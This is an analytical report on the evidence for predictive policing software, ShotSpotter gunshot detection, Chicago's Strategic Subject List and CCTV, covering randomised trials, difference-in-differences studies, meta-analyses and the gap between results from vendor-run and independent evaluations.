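| Patrol areas 15 times as large | 85% |

The pope's visit was therefore not the cause of the problem. Doubling the trial's length would hardly help, because it would still compare the same five districts with the same five others, and lasting differences between them don't average out over time. Larger areas would solve the statistical problem by including more crime, but only if patrols still prevented the same share of it, and one car can't cover 45 boxes as well as it covers three.

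Randomising smaller places is another option. In Medellín, Colombia, researchers randomly chose 384 of 967 high-crime street segments for extra patrols, in a trial that *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026) reanalyses. That trial didn't involve prediction software. Places can also take turns with and without patrols, so that each serves as its own comparison. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill used this crossover design in Pittsburgh for 12 months, with weekly predictions of serious violence (*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, 2020).

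How much a null result tells us depends on the effects it can rule out:

| Trial | Comparison | Change in crime | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Algorithm's map v analyst's map | −1% | −7% to +5% |
| Shreveport | Predictions v ordinary crime map | −4% | −34% to +25% |
| Philadelphia | Predictions and marked car v usual policing | −31% | −73% to +78% |

The results from Shreveport and Philadelphia are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or considerable harm. The Los Angeles trial is much more informative, and suggests that replacing an analyst's map with PredPol's changed total crime by a few percent at most. A small benefit remains quite possible. The difference between the two slopes corresponds to about 4% less crime on algorithm days, and the trial had only about one chance in four of detecting a true effect of that size.

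### Six field studies out of 161

*The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing*, by Youngsub Lee and colleagues (2024), reviewed 161 studies and found only six in which police acted on the predictions. It reports that five of the six showed some effectiveness, but concludes that the evidence is too thin to say that predictive policing works.

Even five successes out of six is too high a count. The proceedings of the National Academies workshop describe all six studies as randomised, but the review shows that at least two were not. One, on traffic enforcement in Nashville, gave no information about a control group. The other compared violent injuries in Cardiff with those in other British cities. The five successes include Philadelphia because the review wrongly calls its 31% reduction significant.

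Several of the six also didn't test prediction software in the usual sense. In Lowell, Massachusetts, researchers identified 34 hot spots from emergency calls and officers' local knowledge, and police drew up tailored plans for a randomly chosen half. Calls about crime fell by 19.8%. This is good evidence for careful problem-solving in high-crime places, but it is little evidence about algorithms. In Indianapolis, patrols had a significant effect in places chosen for overall social harm, including drug overdoses, and no significant effect in ordinary crime hot spots. As in Los Angeles, this pair of results doesn't by itself show that one way of choosing places is better than the other. Shreveport and Philadelphia are the clearest tests of crime prediction, and neither found a significant reduction.

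The Los Angeles trial isn't among the six, presumably because the review excludes tools that rely only on police crime records. This makes the review a poor guide to PredPol, but including the trial's random comparison would have added another null result.

The studies on old data report much better results. Of the 134 that tested a specific prediction model, 130 were favourable. Lee and colleagues suspect publication bias, since researchers are more likely to submit, and journals to accept, studies in which a model beats its rivals. Testing a model on old records is also much easier than persuading a police department to randomise its patrols. No new randomised trial of crime prediction software seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) examines such systems in a simulation of Baltimore.

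## Comparisons of places with and without the technology

Cities rarely place gunshot sensors at random. The closest thing to a randomised trial was in Philadelphia, where Jerry Ratcliffe's team assigned sensors from a company other than ShotSpotter to 17 of 34 camera sites, partly at random. Over eight months, police responses to gunshots rose by 259% near those sites, with no significant increase in confirmed gun crimes compared with the other 17. In other cities, researchers have had to compare areas that got sensors with areas that didn't. They mostly find that police respond faster and collect more evidence, but not that fewer people get shot.

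### Four numbers from Kansas City

Kansas City, Missouri, installed ShotSpotter over about 3.5 square miles in September 2012. Piza, Mohler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*, evaluated it with $503,129 from the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice. (George Mohler co-founded PredPol, but here he is an outside evaluator.) They counted residents' 911 calls about shots fired in the covered area and in a comparison area:

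| | 2007 to September 2012 | September 2012 to 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area with sensors | 2,973 | 5,665 | +2,692 |
| Comparison area | 2,973 | 7,286 | +4,313 |

On its own, the top row suggests that the sensors made things worse, because calls nearly doubled. (Some of the increase is only because the second period is longer.) But calls in the comparison area rose even more. The standard method for such data, difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from the other:

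$$\text{effect} = (5{,}665 - 2{,}973) - (7{,}286 - 2{,}973) = -1{,}621$$

That is 22% fewer calls than the 7,286 in the comparison area. The estimate is right only if the two areas would have had the same change in calls without the sensors, an assumption called parallel trends. Researchers can check only whether the two areas followed similar trends before the installation.

No real neighbourhood matched the covered area exactly, so Piza and colleagues built a synthetic one. They weighted each street elsewhere in the city so that the weighted totals for calls, shootings, arrests, poverty and other factors equalled the covered area's totals. This is why both rows start at 2,973. Matching can only make past trends parallel, although the researchers write that their method meets the parallel trends assumption by construction. If a gang feud had broken out in one area in 2015, the weights wouldn't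 have corrected for it.

The two areas also may not match as perfectly as the researchers say. Their table gives 1,091 earlier gun assaults and robberies in the covered area and 460 in the comparison area. This could be a typing error, but if it isn't, their estimate for those crimes is unreliable.

Fatal shootings give a very different result from calls. Each area had 84 before the installation, and afterwards the covered area had 107 and the comparison area 108. The 95% range runs from 26% fewer deaths to 31% more, so a moderate benefit is possible, but there is no sign of one. Non-fatal shootings were also almost equal, at 389 and 395. If the sensors had reduced gunfire by 22%, we would expect fewer people to be hit. A simpler explanation is that some residents stopped calling because they assumed the microphones had already alerted the police.

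### Fewer calls, but not fewer shootings

Part of the same team studied Chicago again with a different method. Connealy, Piza and colleagues (2024), in *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL*, found only nine earlier studies that tested whether the technology prevents crime. Their results and those of some of the main earlier studies are:

| Study | Sites and period | Comparison | Residents' calls about gunfire | Gun violence |
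|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doucette and colleagues (2021) | 68 large US counties, 1999–2016 | Counties without the technology | – | No significant change in gun homicides |
| Mares and Blackburn (2012) | St. Louis, 2006–2009 | Four similar neighbourhoods | Fell | No discernible change |
| Mares and Blackburn (2021) | St. Louis, after expansion in 2013 and during a four-month suspension in 2016 | Similar neighbourhoods | −30% | No significant change in violent crime |
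| Piza and colleagues | Kansas City, 2007–2019 | Weighted streets | −22% | No significant change |
| Connealy and colleagues | Chicago, 2008–2019 | Weighted police districts | +3%, not significant | No significant change |

SoundThinking is right that a study of whole counties is weak evidence. In Kansas City, the covered area had only 16% of the city's fatal shootings. Even if the sensors had prevented one in five of those shootings, the city's total would have fallen by only about 3%, which a study of whole counties would probably miss. Doucette and colleagues did find 15% fewer gun homicides in counties whose states require a permit to buy a gun, and 21% more in states with a right to carry one. Microphones seem unlikely to have opposite effects depending on gun laws, so other differences between the states may well be responsible.

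Two studies find large benefits. Dennis Mares, who had found no effect on violent crime in St. Louis, estimated that gun assaults in the covered parts of Cincinnati fell by 46% relative to other areas. In Winston-Salem, North Carolina, the Center for Crime Science and Violence Prevention estimated a 24% fall in violent gun crime. Connealy and colleagues cite both results as exceptions but don't say who funded the studies. A third favourable study, by the Policing Project at New York University, reported a significant drop in gun violence in St. Louis in 2021. The Policing Project receives funding from ShotSpotter's maker, according to *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law*. That is a reason to give more weight to Mares and Blackburn, who found no such drop in the city, though it doesn't make the Policing Project's result wrong.

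### Chicago, analysed twice

The two studies of Chicago seem to contradict each other. In their report to the National Institute of Justice, Piza and colleagues compared weighted streets and found significantly more violence where the city had installed sensors. The ten phases of the installation averaged 15.6 more fatal shootings and 77.5 more non-fatal ones than their comparison areas. The later journal article used largely the same data but compared whole police districts, and it found no significant differences.

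Chicago put the sensors where violence was worst, which is a likelier reason for the first result than sensors causing shootings. By 2018, the system covered about 60% of the city, but that part had 80% of the fatal shootings. The rest of the city was much safer and may not have followed the same trend, even after weighting.

The article's figure of a 0.78% increase in fatal shootings is probably a mistake. The underlying estimate is 0.91 more fatal shootings per district, presumably per month because the model uses monthly data. The covered districts averaged about three fatal shootings a month. If this reading is correct, the 95% range runs from 0.7 fewer a month to 2.5 more, which is compatible with either a useful benefit or serious harm. The earlier estimate of 15.6 extra deaths per phase comes to about 0.6 a month, well within this range. The two studies may therefore differ more in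 statistical significance than in their estimates of what happened.

### What did improve

Piza and colleagues used location data from patrol cars to compare responses to alerts and to 911 calls about gunfire, and then checked what police found:

| | Kansas City | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the scene once within 500 metres (alert v call) | 267 v 391 seconds | 139 v 149 seconds |
| Distance between reported location and parked car (alert v call) | 36 v 55 metres | 26 v 31 metres |
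| Ballistic evidence entered in a national database | +30% | No data |
| Odds of recovering a gun after a fatal shooting | 1.24 (0.29 to 5.20) | 1.45 (1.09 to 1.91) |
| Odds of solving a fatal shooting | 1.48 (0.87 to 2.54) | 0.98 (0.78 to 1.24) |
| Odds of solving a non-fatal shooting | 1.07 (0.80 to 1.43) | 1.09 (0.97 to 1.22) |

The odds compare shootings in covered areas with similar ones elsewhere, so 1 means no difference. The brackets give the 95% ranges.

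Officers reached the scene faster in both cities, although the gain in Chicago was only ten seconds. This excludes any time saved because an alert came in before a call. The distances show that officers parked closer to the spot they had been sent to, but not that anyone had fired a gun there. Police in Chicago were also more likely to recover a gun after a fatal shooting. But neither city solved significantly more cases. The Kansas City estimate for fatal shootings is too imprecise to mean much, while the Chicago figures make a large improvement unlikely.

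The 30% increase in ballistic evidence is harder to interpret because Piza and colleagues found an almost identical increase in the surrounding streets, which had no sensors. They describe this as a benefit that spread from the covered area, but something else could equally have caused both increases. The city opened a gun crime intelligence centre in 2014, and the surrounding streets' increase relative to their comparison area began in early 2015. The centre served the whole city, so it would explain the pattern only if it concentrated on violent neighbourhoods.

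The research also weakens the criticism that ShotSpotter alerts lead to heavier policing than 911 calls do. According to a National Institute of Justice summary, alerts did not increase enforcement compared with calls.

### Slower responses to other emergencies

Officers responding to a ShotSpotter alert can't answer other 911 calls at the same time. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (2024; published in the *Journal of Human Resources* in 2026), Topper and Ferrazares estimated the system's effect on ordinary 911 calls, using the different times at which Chicago's police districts got it. After a district got ShotSpotter, dispatchers took 23% longer to send officers to these calls, officers took 13% longer to arrive, and arrests became less likely.

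An earlier draft, *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times* (2023), reports that Chicago police went to about 70 ShotSpotter alerts a day, enough to make delays in responding to other calls plausible. For those calls, dispatch was delayed by one minute and arrival by nearly two. Vogel (2024), in *Will Chicago Learn From Its Past Mistakes With ShotSpotter?*, quotes these figures but wrongly applies them to possible shootings. Police can respond faster to gunfire while taking longer to reach everyone else, and an evaluation that looks only at gunshot alerts would miss those longer waits.

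### After the switch-off

Chicago announced in February 2024 that it would shut down ShotSpotter on September 22 (City of Chicago, 2024). A couple of weeks earlier, a researcher from the Chicago studies had presented the findings to the mayor's staff, but the mayor had already campaigned on ending the contract.

The shutdown lets researchers measure what changes when the technology is removed. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that, in areas that lost their sensors, police responded to the most urgent calls an average of 4.2 minutes faster than before. SoundThinking objects that responses also became faster in areas that never had sensors, and that the analysis does not adjust for seasonal differences.

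Both objections are reasonable, but the company's reply contains the numbers for a better estimate. From March to August 2024, responses were on average 0.7 minutes slower in areas with sensors than in those without. From October to February, after the shutdown, they were 1.7 minutes faster in the areas that had lost sensors than in the others. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore a gain of about 2.4 minutes after removing the citywide improvement. It doesn't remove the seasonal effect, since violent neighbourhoods may have a bigger summer rush than quiet ones. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier would settle this. The estimate is close to the delay of nearly two minutes that Topper and Ferrazares found when the sensors arrived.

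The crime figures since the shutdown are much weaker evidence. WTTW's *Shootings, Homicides Down in Areas Where ShotSpotter Removed* (2025) reports that violent crime was down about 17.8% in areas that lost sensors, and WTTW News' *Steep Drop in Homicides Continued for Full Year After ShotSpotter Was Removed* reports that the decline in homicides lasted at least a year. These figures count against predictions that violence would surge. But crime can fall for other reasons, so they don't show that removing the sensors helped, just as a fall in crime after a purchase doesn't show that a product works.

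They also do not show that nobody died for lack of an alert. The working paper that estimated 49 fewer deaths a year with ShotSpotter was too imprecise to settle the matter, and an effect of that size could easily go unnoticed in a steep general decline. In *Researchers* (2024), an op-ed published shortly before the shutdown, a team at the University of Chicago Crime Lab argued that faster first aid should count in the debate, and published its code so others could check the analysis.

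Another team's study of 627 shootings in Camden, New Jersey, provides the best evidence on how alerts might save lives. Police and ambulances arrived faster after alerts than after 911 calls. Police drove the victim to hospital themselves in 36% of shootings reported by alert, compared with 4% of those reported by call. Death rates didn't differ significantly between the two groups, even though faster arrival and police transport should help someone who is bleeding heavily.

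### What the buyers were promised

When critics say ShotSpotter doesn't reduce gun violence, SoundThinking replies that it shouldn't be expected to. This reply has some merit. The microphones are small and hard to notice, so their presence is unlikely to deter anyone. Any fall in shootings would have to come from what police do after an alert, which the company doesn't control.

According to Piza and colleagues, Kansas City wanted the system in 2012 to improve its response to gunfire and prevent gun crime. The city also expected more ballistic evidence, which would eventually lead to more prosecutions. A congressman helped secure $720,000 for the system, left over from a transport project. Seven years of data show that the city responded faster and probably collected more evidence, but not that it had fewer shootings or solved more cases.

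In a statement quoted in Undark's *In Some Cities, Second Thoughts About Gunshot Detection Sensors* (2024), the company still says its system improves police responses and evidence collection, "ultimately saving lives".

Chicago's requirements for a replacement are more modest than Kansas City's were. WTTW News lists better detection, faster responses, more forensic evidence and quicker first aid, but no reduction in shootings. These goals are more realistic, but the first three are activities, and a vendor could deliver them all without making anyone safer, especially if other emergency calls had to wait longer as a result. Alerts, arrival times and shell casings are easy to count within weeks of installation, but finding out whether fewer people are dying can take years. Reports on a new system therefore tend to focus on activity, which is easy to mistake for success.

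### Chicago's list of people at risk

Chicago has also tried to predict *who* would be involved in gun violence. In March 2013, the police put 426 people on a Strategic Subject List. An algorithm had scored people by how often police had arrested them alongside someone who later became a homicide victim, or alongside an associate of such a person. Commanders were supposed to intervene with the people on their part of the list.

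*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the list for RAND. The researchers compared the 426 people on the list with others who had similar arrest records and links to homicide victims but weren't on it. As in the Kansas City study, they used weights to make the groups alike. Listed people still had higher risk scores on average, so the researchers also adjusted for that.

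Over the next year, listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed. The study wasn't large enough to rule out a benefit, since the 95% range for the odds of being shot runs from about 63% lower to 75% higher. But the list could hardly have made much difference citywide, because only three of the year's 405 homicide victims were on it.

Homicides fell by about 3.9 a month after the list came out, which the police could have presented as a success. Saunders and colleagues tested whether the list caused the fall by repeating the analysis as if the list had started in each of the six previous months. They found a fall of between 4.1 and 6.3 homicides a month for every false start date, so the decline had begun before the list came out.

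The odds of being arrested for a shooting were 2.88 times as high for listed people as for the matched group. This finding became well known, but it rests on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group. At least one of the nine was for a shooting that happened before the list existed. The researchers tested five outcomes, and chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 7% of the time. Listed people were not significantly more likely to be arrested overall. The police told the researchers that officers had looked through the list for suspects after shootings, which would explain the difference in shooting arrests if it is real.

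People on the list were about 50% more likely to have a recorded street contact with police, though some of that may be because officers recorded contacts with them more carefully. Commanders got almost no guidance on what these contacts were for, and more than two thirds of the presentations the researchers watched at police performance meetings didn't mention the list. One of the researchers, John Hollywood, blamed the implementation more than the idea of prediction, according to Fortune (2016).

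The police gave a different measure of success. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, they claimed that three in four of the people shot in 2016 were on the list, which by then had more than 1,000 names. Nobody had independently verified this. Piza and colleagues counted about 4,200 non-fatal shootings a year in Chicago in this period, so a list of little more than 1,000 people couldn't contain three quarters of a year's victims. The police may have been counting everyone the algorithm had scored. A list that long would include more of the victims but be much less useful for deciding whom to help.

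## Meta-analyses of CCTV and crime

One gang feud or one badly matched neighbourhood can distort a comparison like Kansas City's. CCTV has been around long enough for researchers to combine the results of dozens of such comparisons in a meta-analysis. The largest finds that crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras relative to places without them. Independent research therefore supports the technology, but the effect is modest, varies a lot between places, and is much smaller than the successes that helped to sell the cameras.

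### Pooling studies from four crime counts

To pool studies, researchers need the same measure from each of them. Welsh and Farrington (2008), in *Effects of Closed Circuit Television Surveillance on Crime*, use one that requires only four numbers: crimes before and after in the area with cameras (*a* and *b*), and crimes before and after in a control area (*c* and *d*). The relative effect size is

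$$\text{RES} = \frac{a\,d}{b\,c}$$

This has the same form as the odds ratio used in medicine. A value of 1 means that crime changed by the same proportion in both areas, and a value above 1 favours the cameras. The percentage fall relative to the control area is 1 − 1/RES. Two of the studies in the review show how far results can differ:

| | "Hawkeye" (57 railway station car parks) | Cambridge city centre |
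|---|---|---|
| Crimes with cameras, before and after | 794, 214 | 2,600, 2,242 |
| Crimes in control area, before and after | 12,590, 11,335 | 1,324, 968 |
| RES (95% range) | 3.34 (2.73 to 4.08) | 0.85 (0.73 to 0.99) |
| Change relative to control area | −70% | +18% |

Crime in central Cambridge fell by 14% after the city installed 30 cameras, but it fell by 27% in a shopping area without street cameras. Without that comparison, the 14% fall would have looked like a success.

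The next step is to weight the studies. Researchers average the logarithms of the effect sizes, so that a doubling and a halving cancel out, and weight each study by one divided by its variance. If crimes happened independently of each other, the variance would be

$$\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b} + \frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{d}$$

Studies with few crimes therefore get little weight. Crime counts vary more than this formula implies, because a single thief can commit dozens of crimes. To correct for this, Welsh and Farrington multiply each term by a factor that rises with the count and reaches 2 at 1,000 crimes.

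With these weights, Cambridge counts about 1.7 times as much as Hawkeye, and their average is a 30% fall in crime. This calculation, called a fixed-effect model, assumes that cameras have the same true effect everywhere and that the studies differ only by chance. That is implausible here, because the two 95% ranges are so far apart. A random-effects model allows the true effect to differ between places and adds an estimate of that variation to each study's variance. The two studies then count almost equally, and the average becomes a 40% fall, with a 95% range from an 84% fall to more than a doubling of crime. Neither average matches the result in Cambridge or in the car parks.

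### The 40-year review

The Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention commissioned the largest review, which it published as Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2018), in *CCTV and Crime Prevention*. The review covers 80 studies, and the journal version of 2019 pools 76 of them. To qualify, a study had to have cameras as its main measure, crime counts before and after in both a camera area and a control area, and at least 20 crimes in each. The average follow-up was 17 months. Gaffney and colleagues list the pooled effect sizes, which convert to these percentages:

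| | Evaluations | Change in crime | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76 | −12% | −18% to −7% |
| Car parks | 8 | −37% | −58% to −5% |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | −14% | −25% to −2% |
| Property crime | 22 | −14% | −24% to −2% |
| Violent crime | 29 | −5% | −14% to +5% |
| Staff watching live (active) | 54 | −15% | −21% to −7% |
| Recording only (passive) | – | −2% | −7% to +5% |
| Cameras alone | 36 | −8% | −15% to +1% |
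| Cameras and one other measure | 26 | −7% | −15% to +2% |
| Cameras and several other measures | 14 | −34% | −47% to −18% |
| United Kingdom | 34 | −21% | −29% to −11% |

The overall figure is 12% here and 13% in Security World Market's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought*. Rounding could explain the difference. Gaffney and colleagues get 10% from the same result because they treat it as an odds ratio and convert it using assumed numbers of crimes.

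The range of 7% to 18% describes the uncertainty about the *average* effect, so a town can't use it to predict what its own cameras will do. I², the share of the variation between studies that chance can't explain, was 86.4%. As a rough estimate, if the studies were about equally precise, this would imply that the true effects of most schemes lay between halving crime and increasing it by half.

The average reduction in crime has also shrunk over time. Welsh and Farrington (2004), in *Evidence-Based Crime Prevention*, reported a fall of 21%. Their 2008 review pooled 41 studies and found a fall of 16%, with 51% in car parks and no significant effect in city centres, public housing or public transport. The 2019 review also found significant falls in residential areas, so its first author, Eric Piza, said cameras can work in more settings than previously thought.

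The 2008 and 2019 reviews each pooled 34 British evaluations and found similar average falls in crime (19% and then 21%), so better research had not lowered the British results over time. But the number of evaluations from other countries grew from 7 to 42. If all studies had equal weight, the 2019 figures would imply an average fall of only about 5% outside Britain.

No newer estimate seems to have replaced the 2019 one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists a 2020 review by the same researchers, but in January 2026 the College of Policing still drew mainly on the 2019 review of 76 studies.

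### Which part of the scheme works

The 2019 review recommends targeting cameras narrowly at vehicle and property crime and warns against using them as a "stand-alone" measure. Its subgroup results seem to support this advice, but the subgroups overlap so much that it's hard to tell which feature of a scheme made the difference.

Twelve of the 14 evaluations that combined cameras with several other measures were British, as were six of the eight in car parks. None of the British evaluations involved passive cameras, so comparing active with passive monitoring is partly a comparison of Britain with other countries. Live monitoring may well help, but a successful British car park scheme with new fencing, guards and monitored cameras would raise the averages for Britain, car parks, combined measures and active monitoring at once.

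The same problem affects the car park schemes in the 2008 review. All six also included measures such as better lighting, fencing or security staff. The best test of the cameras was at a university in Guildford, where two car parks got better lighting but only one got cameras. Thefts from vehicles fell from 3.0 to 0.8 a month with cameras and from 1.6 to 0.1 without them. These numbers are far too small to show that the cameras failed, especially as their benefit may have spread to the other car park.

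Studies with stronger designs give more reason to doubt the car-park result. *Surveillance cameras and crime* reviews only randomised trials and natural experiments, in which an outside event decided which places got cameras. It reports falls in total crime of 24% to 28% in public streets and urban subway stations, and no benefit in parking facilities, which is nearly the reverse of the usual pattern. Rigorous studies are still scarce. In 2008, Welsh and Farrington knew of no randomised trial of CCTV, and Piza and colleagues cite three in their introduction. The difference may therefore be due to the particular sites studied. Another possibility is that the lighting, fences and guards prevented much of the car crime.

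### What happens without a control area

Welsh and Farrington list 48 evaluations that they excluded, mostly because these had no suitable control area. By a rough count, 26 of the 48 reported a fall in crime or losses, and eight reported a rise. Some of the falls are spectacular. Vehicle crime at a station car park in Lewisham fell by 75%, and burglaries in sheltered housing on Merseyside by 79%. But the actual numbers were 24 crimes falling to 6 and 51 falling to 9, and some of each fall may be regression to the mean. (The list also gives a 483.6% fall in broken windows on public transport in Victoria, Australia. A drop from 700 to 115 is 84%.)

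Weak study designs seem to exaggerate benefits generally. David Weisburd and colleagues found in 2001 that criminal justice studies with weaker designs tended to report larger effects, and Brandon Welsh and colleagues found the same for public surveillance in 2011. There are exceptions, since the randomised and natural experiments also found large falls in crime on streets. A missing control area can also hide a success. In one English town centre, crime stayed flat after the cameras were installed but rose by 13% in a similar area elsewhere.

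If cameras change how much crime the police record, a control area can't correct for it. One study compared five British town centres that had cameras with five that didn't. Hospital records show that assault injuries fell by 13% relative to the control towns, while police records show a 9% relative rise in violent crime. The researchers concluded that the cameras helped police find more fights and stop them before anyone was badly hurt. If they were right, the cameras worked, but the meta-analysis used the police figures and so counted the study as slight evidence against them. The same thing may have happened elsewhere, so the weak results for violence may understate the cameras' benefit.

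The displacement of crime to nearby areas, a common objection to cameras, seems to be less of a problem than one might expect. According to the College of Policing, only six of the 50 studies that looked at neighbouring areas found displacement.

### How far to trust the reviews

The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which assesses the quality of reviews, gives the 2019 review by Piza and colleagues a low confidence rating. Gaffney and colleagues also rate it low, because it has no table describing the individual studies, doesn't assess each study's risk of bias, and doesn't report whether two people screened the studies independently. Yet the College of Policing describes the evidence for an overall reduction in crime as "very strong", based mainly on the same review.

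3ie's ratings of the older versions help to explain this. It gives high confidence to the 2008 review by Welsh and Farrington but low confidence to the journal version, *Public Area CCTV and Crime Prevention* (2009), which reports the same main results. The ratings presumably depend in part on how fully each publication documents its methods. The 2008 review prints the crime counts for most of its studies, so readers can redo the calculations, and the counts for Hawkeye and Cambridge do reproduce the published ranges. The later review's low rating is a reason for caution about its exact figures, but not evidence that cameras don't work.

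Publication bias is probably a smaller problem here than in crime prediction, where nearly all published tests of models on old data were favourable. In the 2008 review, 23 of the 41 pooled studies found no significant effect and three found significantly more crime. The researchers also looked for unpublished reports, and 14 of the 44 studies they included came from a single government evaluation whose published results included failures as well as successes.

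### What the British government bought

That evaluation was Gill and Spriggs's *Assessing the impact of CCTV* (2005). The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had made £170 million available for 684 camera projects, after several years in which more than three quarters of its crime prevention spending went to CCTV. Welsh and Farrington report concern that this funding was based partly on a handful of apparent successes, usually evaluated without control areas.

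Gill and Spriggs report that when one town installed cameras, its neighbours wanted to catch up, and the claimed successes of existing schemes meant planners did not have to consider alternatives. They also report that some applicants for funding distorted their crime statistics to support a bid.

The results were much less impressive than the claims. Of 13 systems with police data, six showed a relatively large fall in crime compared with their control areas. Only two of these falls were statistically significant, and other factors could explain one of them. Judging by the counts in Welsh and Farrington's review, the two were Hawkeye and a residential area that had also received better lighting and anti-burglary schemes. Crime rose in seven areas, but the evaluators didn't attribute the increases to the cameras.

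The cameras didn't clearly make people feel safer either. People who knew about them worried more about becoming victims, perhaps because anxious people are more likely to notice cameras. Even so, more than 70% of respondents supported the cameras in all but one area.

Only one of the 13 schemes was a clear success, but this is compatible with the meta-analyses because many of the schemes covered only a few hundred crimes a year. Evaluations of single schemes this small can't reliably detect a 13% effect, which is the main reason for pooling them. In the town centre where crime stayed flat, for example, the estimated benefit was 11%, close to the pooled average, but the 95% range ran from a 30% fall to a 12% rise.

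Martin Gill told the BBC that the findings would be "disappointing" for supporters of cameras, according to Statewatch's *UK*. A Home Office spokeswoman replied that the police still considered CCTV "essential" for cutting crime. Wiseberg, writing in the security trade press, argued that the technology was fine and blamed the failures on how people had specified, deployed and managed it. Gill and Spriggs did find badly positioned cameras and project managers with no experience of CCTV. But a council that buys cameras gets the planning and management along with the technology, and the combination failed to deliver. Wiseberg also complained that the study left out "thousands of successful private schemes", but offered no evidence that they were successful.

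Groombridge, a lecturer in crime and media who once worked at the Home Office, wrote that the ministry hadn't hidden this research, but that official publicity about cameras had been "entirely positive". According to ASIS's *Study Questions CCTV's Value* (2005), cities abroad that were considering CCTV often cited Britain as proof that it worked.

### Project Green Light in Detroit

Detroit launched Project Green Light in January 2016 to help reduce violent crime. Businesses such as petrol stations pay to install high-definition cameras and a flashing green light, and police watch the video from a central control room. The programme has grown to more than 850 locations, according to WDET's *Justice Department gives Detroit crime reduction programs ‘no effects’ ratings*.

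Carjackings, robberies and shootings declined in the city after the launch. A four-year evaluation by Michigan State University concluded that the programme had "likely contributed" to the declines, but could not determine whether it was largely responsible, as Ferretti and Hunter reported for the Detroit News. A headline about a "significant" decline in crime can easily give readers a stronger impression of the programme's effect.

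Studies with comparison groups found no effect on violence. CrimeSolutions' *Program Profile*, from the US Justice Department's database of evaluated programmes, compares businesses in the scheme with similar ones outside it. Violent crime and disorder did not differ significantly between the two groups, but property crime fell significantly in the first year. A later version of the profile draws on two studies and rates the programme as ineffective against disorder and violent crime. Giovanni Circo led both studies after writing his doctoral dissertation on the programme at Michigan State, *The Effect of Integrated CCTV Camera Systems on Crime in Public Places* (2018).

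FOX 2 Detroit's *‘No effect’* reports a 27% fall in property crime and quotes Moussa Bazzi, a petrol station owner who joined the programme in 2016 and disagrees with the rating. Bazzi says that "the smash and grabs stopped", which fits the research quite well because smash-and-grabs are property crime. Bazzi and the research can both be right about theft while the programme does little about the problem it was meant to solve. The meta-analyses likewise find that cameras reduce property crime more clearly than violence.

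Detroit was running several other programmes against violence at the same time. Michigan State University (2019) evaluated one of these, Project Safe Neighborhoods, and found that shootings in its target area had fallen by 28%. The fall was 19% when compared with a weighted mix of similar areas. The evaluators credited a package that included Project Green Light and three other schemes. The operators of several programmes could therefore claim the same reduction, and adding up their claims would count it more than once.

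### Software that watches the pictures

In its summary of the 2019 review, the Victorian Government in Australia noted that emerging technologies might improve monitoring but that their effectiveness was still untested. As of late 2026, no meta-analysis of AI video analysis and crime seems to have appeared. The published figures come mostly from accuracy tests and police counts, such as those from the face-matching pilot in Croydon.

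The results for active monitoring support the software less than they might seem to. Software can watch every camera all the time, which human operators can't do. In the schemes that Gill and Spriggs evaluated, one control room had between 173 and 520 cameras per operator. But Hawkeye, the scheme with by far the largest fall in crime, had 123 to 153 cameras per operator, so close watching can hardly explain its success. Deterrence, lighting and fencing are more likely reasons, and software would add little to any of them.

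Software might still help where staff miss crimes that police could reach in time. To test this, evaluators could switch on the analysis at randomly chosen camera sites and keep ordinary monitoring at the others. Comparing sites with smart cameras to sites with no cameras would mostly measure the effect of the cameras again.

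## Results when the developer evaluates and when an outsider does

Vendors usually use weaker study designs than outsiders do, so the gaps between their results might have little to do with who did the evaluation. To isolate the evaluator's role, researchers have compared similar studies by developers and by outsiders. In medicine, education and crime prevention, developers and sponsors usually report better results than outsiders do. Bias is one possible reason, but developers may also run their own programmes better, and outsiders tend to test programmes later and under harder conditions.

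### How large the gap is

In 2005, Anthony Petrosino and Haluk Soydan published the best-known comparison in criminology. They pooled 300 randomised trials of programmes meant to stop individuals from offending, and grouped them by how much influence the evaluator had over the treatment. The average effect was about 0.47 standard deviations when the evaluator had also developed the programme, and about zero when the evaluator was an outsider. If half of untreated offenders reoffend, an effect of 0.47 means that about 30% of treated ones do. Petrosino and Soydan also found 12 earlier meta-analyses that tested for the evaluator's influence, 11 of which reported larger effects when evaluators were involved in the treatment.

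All 300 trials were randomised, so weak designs can't explain much of this gap. But the developers and the outsiders were mostly testing different programmes. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* by comparing evaluations of the same education programme. Effects were 1.7 times as large when the developer carried out or paid for the study. They also found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results. A government funder expects a report whatever the outcome, but a company that commissions its own study can choose not to release it.

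Medicine has the most evidence. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combines 75 papers that compare company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. By the first ratio, if 50% of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored studies would.

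The usual quality checks don't explain why sponsored studies report more favourable results. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got the real treatment). If the difference is due to bias, the bias must come from choices these checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often. Cochrane says that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is a little stronger than the evidence allows, because companies choose which products to test and may drop the weak ones before paying for a large trial.

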